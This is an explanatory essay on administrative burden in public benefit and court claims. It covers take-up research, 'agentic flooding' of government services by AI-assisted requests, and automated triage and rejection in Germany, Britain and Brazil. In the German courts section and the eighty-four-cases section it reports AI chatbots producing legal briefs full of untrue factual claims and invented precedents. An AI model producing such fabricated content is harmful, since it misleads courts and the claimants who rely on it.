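# When governments use AI on public claims: adding capacity or rebuilding barriers

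## What does friction do in public services, and what changes when claimants use AI?

Public bodies decide claims, including applications for benefits, requests for refunds or care, objections to refusals, and lawsuits against agencies. Governments now use artificial intelligence (AI) and simpler automation to read documents, sort cases, check entitlement and sometimes decide claims. An agency with more claims than it can handle may shorten the queue by deciding more of them correctly, or by refusing entitled people or putting them off. The two look much alike on a chart of pending cases. The best-known failures are Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to people who had received welfare, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority pursued parents as fraudsters. But long before agencies had computers, the effort of claiming was already turning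 entitled people away.

### One claim, from form to decision

Suppose a woman in the United States works shifts, has two children and earns little enough to qualify for food stamps (SNAP, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program). First she has to know that the program covers people like her. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014), the article that gave this field its standard vocabulary, cites research in which about half of eligible people outside the program believed they did not qualify. Then she has to want the benefit. In a survey of people who probably qualified but received nothing, 27% said they would not apply. Many disliked the idea of living on government handouts, or did not want other shoppers to see them paying with food stamps.

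Of the people who did not take part, 40% cited the paperwork and 37% cited the difficulty of finding time around a job and a family. Natural experiments show that when agencies add requirements such as proof of income, fewer eligible people take part. Compulsory in-person interviews have the same effect. Fewer applicants finished where offices took their fingerprints. Of those who began an application and abandoned it, a quarter blamed the process itself.

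Suppose she gets through and the office approves her. She must still prove at intervals that she remains eligible, and states that asked for this less often ended up with more successful claimants. If the office refuses her, she can object, which means another round of letters and deadlines and perhaps a court at the end of it. Entitled people stop at every one of these points. Few of them show up in the agency's books as a mistake: the person who never applied leaves no record at all, and the one who missed a deadline looks like someone who lost interest. (The surveys are some twenty years old, and many forms have since moved online, so the pattern matters more here than the percentages.)

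### Three costs, and the money nobody claims

Friction is the everyday word for the time, effort, expense, confusion or fear that a person meets in making or defending a claim, whether or not anyone intended it. Scholars call it administrative burden, and Moynihan and colleagues divide it into three costs. Learning costs are the work of finding out that a program exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply. Compliance costs are the forms, documents, appointments and renewals. Psychological costs are the stigma, stress and loss of control that come with having to explain one's private life to an official. In an interview with Thomhave, Moynihan distinguishes burden from red tape, which refers more to the rules themselves than to how people experience them. The same form can place very different burdens on an accountant and a recent immigrant.

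Burdens often serve legitimate purposes, as Moynihan and colleagues say. A program for poor people, for example, has to find out who is poor. But burdens also lower take-up, the share of eligible people who receive a benefit. Moynihan and colleagues put take-up near 100% for Social Security pensions and Medicare, which Americans get more or less regardless of income. For programs that test income, they put it at about two-thirds for food stamps, 50–70% for Medicaid (health insurance for people on low incomes) and 30–60% for unemployment insurance. When Congress replaced the main cash benefit for poor families in the 1990s with one that had stricter conditions, take-up fell from around 80% to about half.

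Those comparisons are only suggestive because the programs differ in many other ways. Experiments are better evidence. Reminders from the US tax service to people who seemed to qualify for a wage subsidy, the Earned Income Tax Credit, raised take-up by 41% among those who had not claimed at first. Helping people fill in the food stamp application produced almost 80% more applications than only telling them they were eligible. I think the second result is more informative because both groups already knew about the money. The evidence for psychological costs is weaker. Letters meant to remove the stigma from the same tax credit had no measurable effect, and electronic cards, which made food stamps less conspicuous at the till, had mixed results.

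### Cutting a program without changing the law

If friction reduces take-up, whoever controls the friction controls part of the budget. In 1984 the political scientist Michael Lipsky called this "bureaucratic disentitlement", in which governments shrink what they owe people through "largely obscure 'bureaucratic' actions and inactions", with no vote and no public argument. He had already described the ordinary version in his book *Street Level Bureaucracy*, where front-line agencies that can seldom charge for their services ration them in other ways, for example by leaving clients to bear burdens before they get any service.

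Gary Blasi, a lawyer who ran homelessness litigation for a legal aid office in Los Angeles, described one case at the end of the 1980s in *Litigation Strategies for Addressing Bureaucratic Disentitlement*. The county's General Relief program gave homeless applicants hotel vouchers while their applications were pending. In 1983 Blasi's side found that welfare offices were turning away hundreds of homeless people because they lacked a birth certificate or driver's license. Welfare workers said the strictness of the rule varied with demand. On December 12 a telephone survey found 206 vacancies in the voucher hotels. On December 20 a judge barred the county from withholding emergency shelter from otherwise eligible people while it checked their identity. In the first week of January a repeat survey found fewer than twelve vacancies.

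Blasi was counsel for one side, and winter may have filled some of those rooms, but it is unlikely to have filled nearly all of them in two weeks. The law on who qualified for relief did not change between December and January. In 1984, a senior county official told an audience that the process was designed "quite frankly to be exclusionary".

Governments can add or remove friction, often without attracting much attention. Moynihan and colleagues traced Medicaid in Wisconsin under three governors. Two, a Republican and a Democrat, shortened forms, accepted applications by phone or online and enrolled some people automatically from state records, and enrollment rose. The third, Scott Walker, introduced a renewal fee and a longer waiting period for people who missed a premium. Few of these changes drew as much attention as a change in eligibility would have. Moynihan and colleagues also point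 out that an official can defend an added burden as a guard against fraud, whatever the real purpose, and an outsider will struggle to prove otherwise.

### What AI does to the three costs

Most of the food stamp claim consists of reading, writing, gathering documents and waiting, and software can now take over much of this. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) describes how AI agents can lower each of the claimant's costs. It defines agents as systems built on large language models (the technology behind ChatGPT) with some autonomy and access to some tools, even if only web search. An agent can lower learning costs by putting regulations into plain language, checking a person's circumstances against the rules, or watching for benefits she has never heard of. It can lower compliance costs by drafting the letter, working through the agency's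 website, finding and attaching the documents, and keeping track of the deadline. Psychological costs fall because she deals with the office less. The agent keeps a record of the case history, so she does not have to repeat it to each new official, and it can chase progress or answer a rejection.

People file more claims when filing takes less effort. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%, and AI could have a larger effect. Better-prepared claims may also be worth more, just as a good accountant can find a larger refund. Firms that file claims in bulk for a share of the proceeds have an interest in both more claims and larger ones.

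Schmitz and colleagues call the result agentic flooding, a surge in the volume or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains a government service. Quantitative flooding means more requests, and qualitative flooding means longer or more complicated ones. Under this definition, the extra requests can be legitimate. If every eligible family in a state used a chatbot to apply for food stamps next month, the welfare offices would be flooded with applications from the people the program is meant to serve.

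### Eighty-four cases

To see whether this is happening, Schmitz and colleagues had a language model with web search list services that might be under pressure in 12 countries and 13 areas of government, from benefits and tax to public consultations. This produced 2,288 candidates. They used further rounds of model calls to gather and criticise evidence, and a human reviewer made the final decision on each case. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed accordingly, and a public statement by an official or a reputable outside source that AI was involved. The third condition eliminated the most candidates. This left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. Officials blamed AI in 58 of them, and only outside sources did in the other 26.

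In 87% of the 84 cases of flooding they found, a person used a language model to write something legally sophisticated and did the rest by hand. Requests became more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, with both happening in 42. Courts and legal services accounted for 19 cases, and benefits and social protection for only 9. I would not read much into the low count for benefits, because AI use is easy to spot in a 40-page letter full of invented precedents, while a standard benefit form filled in by an AI agent looks like any other form.

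Schmitz and colleagues say their method supports no causal claim about AI and no estimate of how common flooding is. They looked only for positive cases, only 25 of the 84 come with figures on volume over time, and some of those series begin to climb before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They do argue that any other explanation would require officials in many countries and services to have made the same mistake independently. That is a reasonable argument, but the officials may not have reached their views independently. They read the same news as everyone else, and an office that wants more staff has some reason to prefer a dramatic new explanation to a familiar one. The 84 cases are best read as a well-organised list of places where people in a position to know suspect that AI is contributing to flooding.

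### The German social courts

One of those places is Germany, where social courts hear disputes over benefits, pensions and health insurance, and claimants pay no court fees. The state of Hesse publishes the fullest figures, in its higher social court's annual report, *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (Hessisches Landessozialgericht, 2026). The figures below show new cases at the state's seven lower social courts, in total and for three areas of law.

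| Year | All new cases | Health insurance | Basic income for jobseekers | Accident insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 22,402 | 4,560 | 6,530 | 1,258 |
| 2018 | 27,879 | 10,720 | 6,136 | 1,144 |
| 2020 | 23,245 | 6,950 | 5,058 | 1,117 |
| 2022 | 18,593 | 4,703 | 3,425 | 908 |
| 2024 | 17,067 | 2,798 | 3,461 | 926 |
| 2025 | 20,330 | 3,117 | 4,927 | 924 |

The rise of almost 20% in 2025 continued into 2026, with 6,138 new cases in the first quarter, up 46% from 4,193 a year earlier. Urgent applications, in which claimants ask for a provisional order because they need the money now, rose from 15% of new cases in 2025 to 23% in that quarter. Still, 2025 had fewer new cases than any year from 2016 to 2020, and the 2018 jump, which came from health insurance disputes years before claimants had AI chatbots, was considerably larger.

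German judges disagree about AI's role in the rise in cases. In Rath's interview *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht* (2026), the president of the Federal Social Court ties the surge in urgent cases to AI and warns that it could block the courts. In Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026), the court's president similarly writes that much points to AI as a main cause of the jump. The Hessian court attributes the number of cases first to a weak economy and rising living costs. It mentions AI mainly as a reason each case takes longer, because litigants submit very long briefs with untrue factual claims and faulty citations, then answer the court's questions with more of the same. In Schmitz and colleagues' terms, Duisburg reports quantitative flooding and Hesse mostly qualitative flooding.

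The table does not show whether hardship or chatbots caused the rise in cases. Accident insurance cases stayed flat while basic income cases rose by 42%, which suggests hardship, since a chatbot can write about an industrial injury as easily as about a rent payment. But poor claimants also have the most trouble finding a lawyer, and so the most reason to use a chatbot. A parliamentary question printed by the Bundestag (2026) gives 1,619 specialist lawyers in social law and 11,314 in employment law. Someone whose benefit has stopped and who cannot find a lawyer has both a financial need to bring a case and a reason to use a chatbot.

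Not all of these cases are hopeless. In *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (2026), the social policy scholar Stefan Sell reports figures that welfare groups and a lawyers' association released on Germany's jobcentres, the offices that pay basic income. From January to July 2026, formal objections rose by 31%, lawsuits by about 19% and urgent court applications by 125% compared with the year before. About one in three of the lawsuits that ended in 2025 led to at least a partial correction of the decision. Among successful objections, 51% succeeded because of an error or omission by the office. These groups campaign for claimants, and the newer cases may be weaker, since the success rates predate most of the surge. But if close to a third of the extra lawsuits have merit, a large part of the increase comes from people whose cases the jobcentre decided wrongly.

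The strain has also been milder than the warnings suggested. With the same 82 judge posts, Hesse's lower courts closed almost 8% more cases in 2025 than the year before. The average lawsuit took 20.7 months, up from 20, but urgent cases got faster. In Duisburg, the average case length fell from 14.8 months to 13.65.

### Two families of response

Schmitz and colleagues say a government can respond to a surge by suppressing demand or increasing capacity. To suppress demand, it can add friction by charging fees, capping requests, requiring people to appear in person or closing a digital channel, or it can make claims less worthwhile by cutting the benefit or narrowing eligibility. To increase capacity, it can hire staff, redesign the service so that claims arrive in a form that is quick to check, or use AI to process them. Governments had responded in some way in just over half of the 84 cases.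 They added friction in 14, as when Japanese authorities used internet addresses to block comments on an energy plan. They made small redesigns in 13, such as a South Korean service for checking whether a cited court case exists. They introduced AI tools in 21, mostly for a single step.

Governments can introduce a fee almost at once wherever a payment system exists, whereas a serious redesign takes years and often a new law. Schmitz and colleagues therefore expect governments in a hurry to choose friction, which deters poor and less digitally confident people most. Both kinds of response already appear in the German debate. In November 2026 the state justice ministers called for measures against AI-written urgent applications, possibly including a protective fee, according to the newspaper taz (2026). In June the judges' association NRV (2026) had suggested that courts offer claimants an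 assisted digital way to file, which would target bad briefs without restricting access.

AI tools are the largest of the three groups, and Schmitz and colleagues count them all as capacity. That seems right for software that sorts thousands of comments on a local plan. I am less sure about Brazil, where officials want better detection of AI-forged medical certificates in claims for disability benefit. A detector that catches forgeries frees up staff, but one that also flags genuine certificates makes sick people prove their illness a second time, and some of them will give up, as the food stamp applicants did. I have the same doubt about two ideas from the Hessian court, which would like software to check claimants' income and assets and to cut long briefs down to the essential facts. Shortening briefs could harm claimants if the software removes facts that matter to their case. Schmitz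 and colleagues did not measure what any of the responses achieved, so we can't tell from their count of 21 which tools helped an agency decide claims and which helped it avoid them.

Los Angeles County had a system of the second kind by the end of the 1980s. Its computer cut people off General Relief without a human decision. It mailed the notice to the recipient and alerted a caseworker at the same time, and the caseworker could step in if she thought the cut was wrong. The county expected to save nearly $10 million, and it expected 75 to 80% of the people it cut off to reapply immediately.

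## What separates added capacity from a rebuilt barrier?

Los Angeles County said that most of the people its computer cut off would reapply at once. If so, its savings had to come from the payments those people missed before returning and from the people who never came back. A computer that paid the same people sooner would also have shortened the caseworkers' queue, so an observer can tell the two systems apart only by looking at what happens to entitled people.

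Capacity is the number of claims an agency can decide correctly and on time with the staff, money and tools it has. A tool adds capacity if the agency uses it to decide more claims correctly and on time, without placing a greater burden on claimants. A tool rebuilds a barrier if the workload falls because the agency refuses, delays or discourages eligible people.

"Correctly" rules out two kinds of mistake. A wrongful refusal is a denial, cut, freeze or debt that an agency imposes on someone who was entitled, and a wrongful payment is money that goes to someone who was not entitled to it. "Puts off" is harder to measure. An office that scared away half its applicants could still have good statistics if it decided every remaining claim correctly within a week. The count therefore has to start from everyone who is eligible, including those who never file.

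The same arrangement can add capacity or rebuild a barrier. Daw, Pache and Zhou describe two versions of the compulsory food stamp interview in *Due Process on Hold* (2026). In a field experiment in Los Angeles, applicants could call for the interview when it suited them, and approvals rose by 6%. Missouri also told applicants to call in, but had too few people to answer. Some applicants called ten or twenty times, and callers gave up on 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue. Nearly half of the state's denials were for a missed procedural step rather than a finding of ineligibility. A federal judge ruled that the state had violated the applicants' right to due process.

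### Effect first, intent separately

Losing a month's money harms an entitled person whether or not officials intended it. New Zealand passed a law in 2025 requiring its social development ministry to check people on certain benefits at least once every 52 weeks. The note accompanying the bill promised that automated decisions would handle parts of the reviews and free up frontline staff. In August 2026 the ministry confirmed that it had wrongly suspended some people's payments because staff could not keep up with the paperwork, according to News Wire's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (2026). The measure was presented as a way to add capacity, and nobody seems to have wanted the suspensions.

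Moynihan attributes burden to inattention and lack of capacity as well as deliberate design. His examples of deliberate design are Florida and North Carolina, which complicated their unemployment insurance applications to reduce spending. About 10% of unemployed people in North Carolina received the benefit, compared with 57% in New Jersey, though the states' eligibility rules also differ.

Intent still matters for blame, and it helps predict what an agency will do once someone points out the harm. Officials who wanted a barrier will probably replace it with another, while those who built one by accident have little reason to defend it. But proof of intent usually arrives years late, if at all, and an auditor who waited for it would let the harm continue.

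### Compared with what?

A tool's mistakes mean little unless compared with those of the system it replaced, which was often bad. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluation as Due Process* that state agencies handled nearly half of food stamp denials in 2023 improperly or without adequate notice. During much of 2020, more than a third of applicants for unemployment insurance waited over a month for their money. American courts consider whether a procedure creates a "risk of erroneous deprivation", and Ho and colleagues want agencies to measure whether that risk is greater with people or machines.

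A long queue is also a form of friction, and it gets longer when people hang up and call again. Suppose 100 people need an interview, callers abandon a third of all calls, and everyone who hangs up calls back. The office then receives 150 calls (100, then 33, then 11, and so on) for 100 interviews. Erlang-A, the standard staffing formula for call centres, assumes that people who hang up never call back. Food stamp applicants do call back, because they have nowhere else to go, so Daw and colleagues find that the formula recommends too few staff. In their model, an agency can reach the same waiting times with fewer new hires if it also shortens calls or asks people to renew less often.

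However, this comparison can make a poor tool seem acceptable, because almost any tool looks good next to an office where nobody answers the phone. A fair test also compares the tool with what the agency could have done with the same money, data and staff.

### How a tool turns eligible people away

**Opaque triage.** Triage sorts claims into those an agency decides at once, those it sends for checks and those it leaves to wait. Suppose software scores each claim by its resemblance to past claims that turned out well. The agency pays high-scoring claims within days and puts low-scoring ones in a pile for manual review. A claimant in the pile sees only "in progress". Her low score may come from a misspelling of her employer's name in a database, but she can't correct an error she doesn't know about. She also can't appeal, because nobody has refused her claim. If 10,000 claims a month join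 the pile and staff can decide 4,000, then after five months 30,000 people are waiting, and the next one to join will wait seven and a half months.

Triage can also shorten the wait for everyone if software settles the easy claims and the agency spends the staff time saved on the hard ones. The key measure is how long valid claims in the slow pile take compared with before the tool arrived. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) points out that claimants often do not know why an agency refused them, and that leaving them to work it out reduces the government's workload.

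**Automated rejection** happens when an agency treats a mismatch between two records as enough reason to deny a claim. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, also pays Child Benefit, which parents generally lose if they move abroad. In 2025 the Home Office compared HMRC's list of claimants with airline passenger data and passed back the names of people who seemed to have left the country. HMRC stopped their payments immediately and wrote to ask them for proof that they lived in Britain. It ended the benefit if they didn't reply within a month.

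Lawyers call this a reversed burden of proof, because the claimant must disprove the agency's finding before the agency has established it. HMRC put 23,794 claimants in that position, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). The passenger data recorded plans to travel, so a family that cancelled its holiday could look like one that had emigrated. It covered only flights, so people who flew out and came home by ferry seemed never to have returned. In Northern Ireland, a traveller can fly out of Belfast and come back through Dublin and over the land border. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), told a parliamentary committee that 744 of the 826 claimants it had queried there were eligible. Across the whole exercise, HMRC had closed about 23,700 cases by late July 2026, finding 14,400 claimants eligible and 9,300 ineligible.

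Both totals are uncertain. HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, so some of the 9,300 may be eligible parents who gave up. It also let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so some of the 14,400 may not qualify.

HMRC used the same kind of data well in a 2024 pilot. Experienced staff first searched payroll records for signs of a job in Britain, which removed 12% of the matches before anyone lost a payment. Of the enquiries HMRC then opened, 61% ended with a finding that the claimant was ineligible. For the full rollout, HMRC had only temporary staff, judged the payroll check too difficult for them and moved it to the end of the process. When it brought back a simplified version of the check in the autumn, it restored 5,327 payments automatically.

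HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff, not an automated system, made every decision to suspend payments. The matching was not AI either. But when staff stop a payment because a name is on a list, without checking the name first, their decisions are no more accurate than the list. In mid-November 2025 HMRC was still telling the Cabinet Office that it expected around 64% of cases to be ineligible, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. The figure in July was 39%.

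**Deterrent complexity.** An agency can also deter people by making the process exhausting, even when it has not already decided against them. HMRC sent everyone it had linked to a trip to the European Economic Area a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, while other claimants received six pages. Parents had to find return tickets, a school letter, bank statements and a summary of their medical records. HMRC had predicted a "small additional administrational burden" and never tested the longer form. Once complaints reached MPs and newspapers, it took two to four weeks to simplify the process, which is consistent with HMRC having created an unwanted barrier by mistake.

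A chatbot that cannot pass a confused claimant to an official is a barrier like Missouri's phone line, even though it always answers. The work of disputing a debt can deter people in a similar way. If they need years of old payslips to dispute a £200 debt, some people who owe nothing will pay it.

### Two tools that clear the same queue

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims in one month, of which 70,000 are valid. Staff can decide 50,000 claims without error. Tool A approves the 50,000 clearest claims, 1,000 of them wrongly. Tool B refuses 50,000 claims because some detail does not match a government database, and 25,000 of those claims are valid. In both cases staff decide the other 50,000.

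| After one month | No tool | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims still waiting | 50,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Valid claims paid | 35,000 | 70,000 | 45,000 |
| Valid claims refused | 0 | 0 | 25,000 |
| Invalid claims paid | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

Without a tool, staff take claims as they come, so 70% of those they decide are valid. Wisconsin's tool for unemployment claims was roughly like Tool A, and California's freeze on unemployment payments was roughly like Tool B.

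If one in five of the people wrongly refused appeals, and 90% of those 5,000 appeals succeed, Tool B's agency reverses 4,500 refusals. Its overturn rate, as a share of all refusals, is 9%. An agency could present that as 91% accuracy, although half the refusals were wrong and 20,500 valid claims remain unpaid. As a share of appealed refusals, the overturn rate would be 90% if nobody else appealed, and 45% if the people rightly refused appealed just as often and always lost.

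The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, whom Daw and colleagues discuss, studied disability benefits and argued that burdensome appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors. By April 2026, HMRC had paid compensation to only 51 of the roughly 14,000 eligible claimants whose money it had stopped. To find errors that appeals miss, an auditor would have to draw a random sample of refusals and decide them again.

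The table gives one reason not to condemn Tool B outright. With it, the agency pays 45,000 valid claims that month, 10,000 more than it would with no tool. If the surge lasts only a month, this advantage disappears, because staff without a tool could clear the leftover claims the next month and pay everyone with a valid claim, half of them late. But if 100,000 claims keep arriving every month, the queue without a tool grows by 50,000 a month, and after a year a new applicant faces a twelve-month wait, which might do more harm than Tool B.

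It would still be a poor choice, because the agency could use the same database check the other way round. Tool B flags 50,000 claims and leaves 50,000 alone, and 45,000 of the unflagged claims are valid. If the agency paid all the unflagged claims automatically and gave the flagged ones to its staff, it would pay all 70,000 valid claims, along with 5,000 invalid ones. The software, the data and the number of staff would stay the same, and the agency would only move its staff to the claims where the machine is least reliable.

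### How bad can Tool A get?

Tool A's advantage depends on how often it errs and on how much weight a wrongful payment deserves. A weight of four, for instance, means that one wrongful payment does as much harm as four wrongful refusals. Tool B leaves 20,500 people wrongly refused after appeals, so the two tools do equal harm when Tool A's wrongful payments, multiplied by the weight, reach 20,500.

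| Tool A's wrongful payments | Share of its approvals | Weight at which the tools tie |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 20.5 |
| 5,000 | 10% | 4.1 |
| 10,000 | 20% | about 2 |
| 20,500 | 41% | 1 |

At the original 2%, someone would prefer Tool B only if they considered a wrongful payment more than twenty times as bad as a wrongful refusal. At 10%, which the reversed database check also produces, five times as bad is enough. Real programs already run near that level. Almost 11% of US food stamp payments contain errors, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud* (2026), although that rate also counts eligible households that received the wrong amount. The tie points slightly favor Tool B because they leave out what the 4,500 successful appellants went through to get their money.

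Comparing Tool A with no tool is a harder test than comparing it with Tool B. At 1,000 wrongful payments, Tool A gets 35,000 valid claims paid sooner, or 35 for each wrongful payment. At 10,000, the ratio falls to 3.5. If the surge was a one-off, an agency might reasonably prefer to let people wait a month and pay only valid claims, provided claimants can manage that long, which people waiting for food money often cannot.

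Tool A's error rate will also probably rise. Once people learn which claims the software approves, dishonest applicants will copy them, and the agency will keep paying a wrongly approved monthly benefit until someone notices. The first month's error rate may therefore understate later errors, so the agency needs to keep checking a share of the approvals.

### Systems that do both

Most real systems mix the two tools. Brazil's national social security institute, INSS, added AI to its app in 2018, when about two million requests were pending. The software groups waiting claims by similarity and picks out those it can handle without an official. For each of these, it grants the claim, asks for another document or refuses. In the first half of 2025 it granted 263,188 claims for six kinds of benefit and refused 280,231, according to the institute's internal audit, *Automação da Análise dos Requerimentos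 de Benefícios* (2026).

The grants mostly look like added capacity, but a pension granted quickly at the wrong amount is only partly a correct decision. In 50 of the 60 awards that the auditors examined, the monthly income differed from the figure the app had shown the applicant, and the system did not guarantee people a chance to add documents.

The refusals are worse. Of the 261 that the auditors sampled, 110 happened because something the claimant had typed into an extra field conflicted with the attached documents or the government's own records. In many of these cases, then, the agency already had evidence that should have made it ask a question. A 55-year-old woman, a rural worker who cannot read, had her daughter file her claims through the app. The woman told Rest of World in 2025 that she had documents proving her health condition but INSS kept refusing her. *Balancing efficiency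 and public interest* (Nicolás and Sampaio, 2024) also finds mixed results in government audits, with faster grants but more automatic denials and new barriers for people with few digital skills.

Brazil's staff did no better than its software on the simplest measure. The federal audit court found faults in 13.20% of the refusals that officials made by hand in 2023 and in 10.94% of the automatic refusals from early 2024, as Correio da Manhã (2025) reported. The software's advantage is probably smaller than it seems, because software tends to get the simpler cases. In a further 28.64% of the automatic cases, the court found inconsistencies that could have caused a wrong refusal, according to Anota Manaus.

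A shorter queue also does not show whether INSS added capacity or rebuilt a barrier. The queue fell from 3.13 million claims in February 2026 to 1.55 million in July (O Popular, *Fila do INSS cai para 1,55 milhão em julho*, 2026). From January to May, INSS granted an average of 683,800 claims a month and refused 668,600, both around 70% more than in 2021. The refused share went from 50% to 49%, so the agency did not shorten the queue simply by refusing a larger share of claims. But if 11% to 13% of its refusals were still faulty, it was issuing 73,000 to 88,000 faulty refusals a month while the queue shrank.

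An average across such a system would hide the difference between automatic grants and refusals, so each should be judged separately. INSS could keep the automatic grants and send every proposed refusal to an official. For the six benefits its auditors studied, that would add about 47,000 claims a month to staff workloads. The extra work would be worthwhile only if those officials, with the documents available, made fewer mistakes than their colleagues did in 2023.

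## When is a barrier to claiming justified?

If a benefit took no effort to claim, people who hardly need it would claim it too, and an agency with a fixed budget would have less left for people who need it more. For this reason, economists have argued since the 1970s that making benefits somewhat hard to claim helps the poor, even after counting the trouble it causes them.

### The ordeal argument

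Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, consider a government that cannot observe need directly. It sees only signs of need, such as reported income, which people can manipulate. So it might impose an ordeal, a burden that it hopes only people in real need will bear. In their example, two people qualify for the same payment, which would give one of them 100 units of well-being and the other 10. If the effort of claiming reduces each person's well-being by 11 units, the first still claims, for a net gain of 89, and the second does not.

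So far the ordeal has only made the needy claimant worse off, but she gains if the government spends the savings on her. Suppose there are 100 people like her and 100 like the other claimant, and each payment is $1,000. Without an ordeal, all 200 apply, the program costs $200,000, and total well-being rises by 11,000 units. If an ordeal keeps the second group away, the same $200,000 pays the first group $2,000 each. Say the larger payment is worth 150 units to a needy person and 15 to one of the others. The ordeal must then reduce an applicant's well-being by more than 15 units to keep the others away. If it reduces it by 16, each needy claimant has a net gain of 134 units instead of 100, and the total gain rises to 13,400.

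Nichols and Zeckhauser find the same effect when the burden is a limit on earnings. In their model, a stricter limit makes a low earner work less than she would like, but it also makes passing as poor less attractive to a high earner. The transfer can therefore rise from 1.25 to 1.575, which leaves the low earner better off overall. They suggest that the "demeaning qualification tests and tedious administrative procedures" of real welfare programs may sort applicants in a similar way.

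A burden sorts claimants best when it falls more heavily on people who need the money less. Queues might do this, because a well-paid person gives up more earnings by waiting an hour. If the burden falls more heavily on the needy, it can keep out the people the money is meant to help.

The best field evidence for the argument comes from Indonesia. *Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment run with the government in 400 villages. The program paid very poor families about $130 a year for six years. In a random half of the villages, officials followed their usual procedure. They listed households likely to qualify, visited them, asked about 30 or so things, such as their roof and whether they owned a motorbike, and enrolled everyone who passed. In the other villages, families had to travel up to a few kilometres to a registration site, wait in line and take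 the same test.

The families who got the money in the application villages were poorer than those who got it under the usual procedure, consuming 21% less per person. The very poorest households were also twice as likely to receive it as under the usual procedure, which often missed them. The researchers estimate that, on the same budget, the application system reduced the poverty gap (how far poor households fall below the poverty line) by 29 to 41% more than home visits, even after counting the time that unsuccessful applicants lost.

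This is good evidence for a small ordeal but rather poor evidence for a large one. The researchers also varied the distance to the registration site. A longer trip reduced applications, but the people who still applied were no poorer. Their model suggests that better-off families stayed away mainly because they expected to fail the test, so applying wasn't worth even half a day's trouble. About 40% of the very poor never applied either.

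### Fraud and contests

Unemployment insurance during the pandemic showed that making benefits too easy to claim can lead to losses large enough to justify a lot of inconvenience for claimants. Congress let people claim a new benefit by certifying their own eligibility, and did not require proof of past work until the end of 2020. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated in 2023 that fraud in the pandemic unemployment programs totaled $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11 to 15% of everything they paid.

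But they justify only the kinds of inconvenience that stop thieves. Much of the fraud involved stolen identities, and someone filing hundreds of claims in other people's names will put up with a longer form. Schmitz and colleagues likewise argue that friction may not deter people who act in bad faith during AI-driven surges. Checking names against payroll or bank records targets thieves, whereas a longer form mostly discourages honest applicants. Identity checks can also exclude honest people, as when Los Angeles turned away homeless people in 1983 for lack of a birth certificate, so an agency needs another route for people without papers.

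Competition between claimants is a better reason for a barrier. *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems*, by mySociety, a British charity that runs websites for dealing with public bodies, separates claims that benefit only the claimant from "zero sum" ones, where one person's success is another's failure. Suppose 500 researchers compete for 100 grants. If AI lets each of them submit six proposals instead of one, reviewers must read 3,000, but the funder still awards 100 grants and nobody's chances improve. All the researchers would be better off with a cap on proposals.

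In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, announced a cap of six applications a year from each lead researcher, starting in late September. It had found some who submitted more than 40 in a single round. The cap does not affect most researchers, and unlike with a fee, a bigger budget does not make it easier to bear.

Public consultations can turn into contests too, if officials treat the number of letters as a measure of support. RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood* describes how supporters of a Sydney go-kart track that risked losing its lease used AI to help send the council 3,682 submissions. The previous record was 800. The track's operator boasted that staff would need 45 days to read them. RadicalxChange, which campaigns for new forms of democratic participation, opposes friction even here, because a fee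 or a cap would apply equally to a bot campaign and to a resident who can finally put her views into words. It proposes software that looks for positions with support across opposing groups, so that ten thousand identical letters would count as one view.

Food stamps and disability benefits are not contests in this sense, because one family's award does not cancel another's. But applicants share a queue, and a surge in claims that lengthens it hurts everyone further back.

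### Who gave up

Two American studies together test whether burdens on claimants keep out the right people. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) examines the Social Security Administration's closure of 118 field offices. Staff in these offices help people apply for disability benefits but do not decide the medical question, so a closure made applying harder without changing the medical standard. The study compares areas that lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs several years later.

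Applications fell by 10% and the number of people awarded benefits by 16%, and the drop lasted at least two years. The average application became about 7% less likely to succeed (0.84 divided by 0.90 is 0.93), whereas it would have become more likely to succeed if the closures had mainly deterred people who didn't qualify. In each postal area, the closures removed 3.3 applications and 2.6 awards a quarter, though ordinarily only about half of all applications succeeded. Some of the lost awards may belong to people who did apply but were rejected because they lacked help.

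Applications fell most among the least educated. They fell by 14% among people who had not finished high school and by 5% among college graduates, according to a summary of the study by the Becker Friedman Institute, an economics institute at the University of Chicago. Applications also fell by 34% among people with moderate disabilities and 17% among those one step below the most severe, but by only 3.3% among the most severely disabled and 4.8% among the least disabled.

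Deshpande and Li estimate that the closures cost society 5.4 times what they saved, but the result depends on who is considered to deserve the benefit. If only the most severely disabled do, the closures saved more than they cost. The law currently sets a less strict standard, and a society that wanted the stricter one could legislate for it.

They also explain why Nichols and Zeckhauser's prediction failed here. A burden that takes time costs high earners more, but one that takes mental effort, such as a complicated form, may be harder for the intended recipients, in which case the same model predicts worse targeting. The deterred applicants behaved as though their time were worth $100 an hour, which is hard to believe of people with low earnings. More likely, the process was difficult for them in ways beyond the time it took, or they misjudged what they were giving up.

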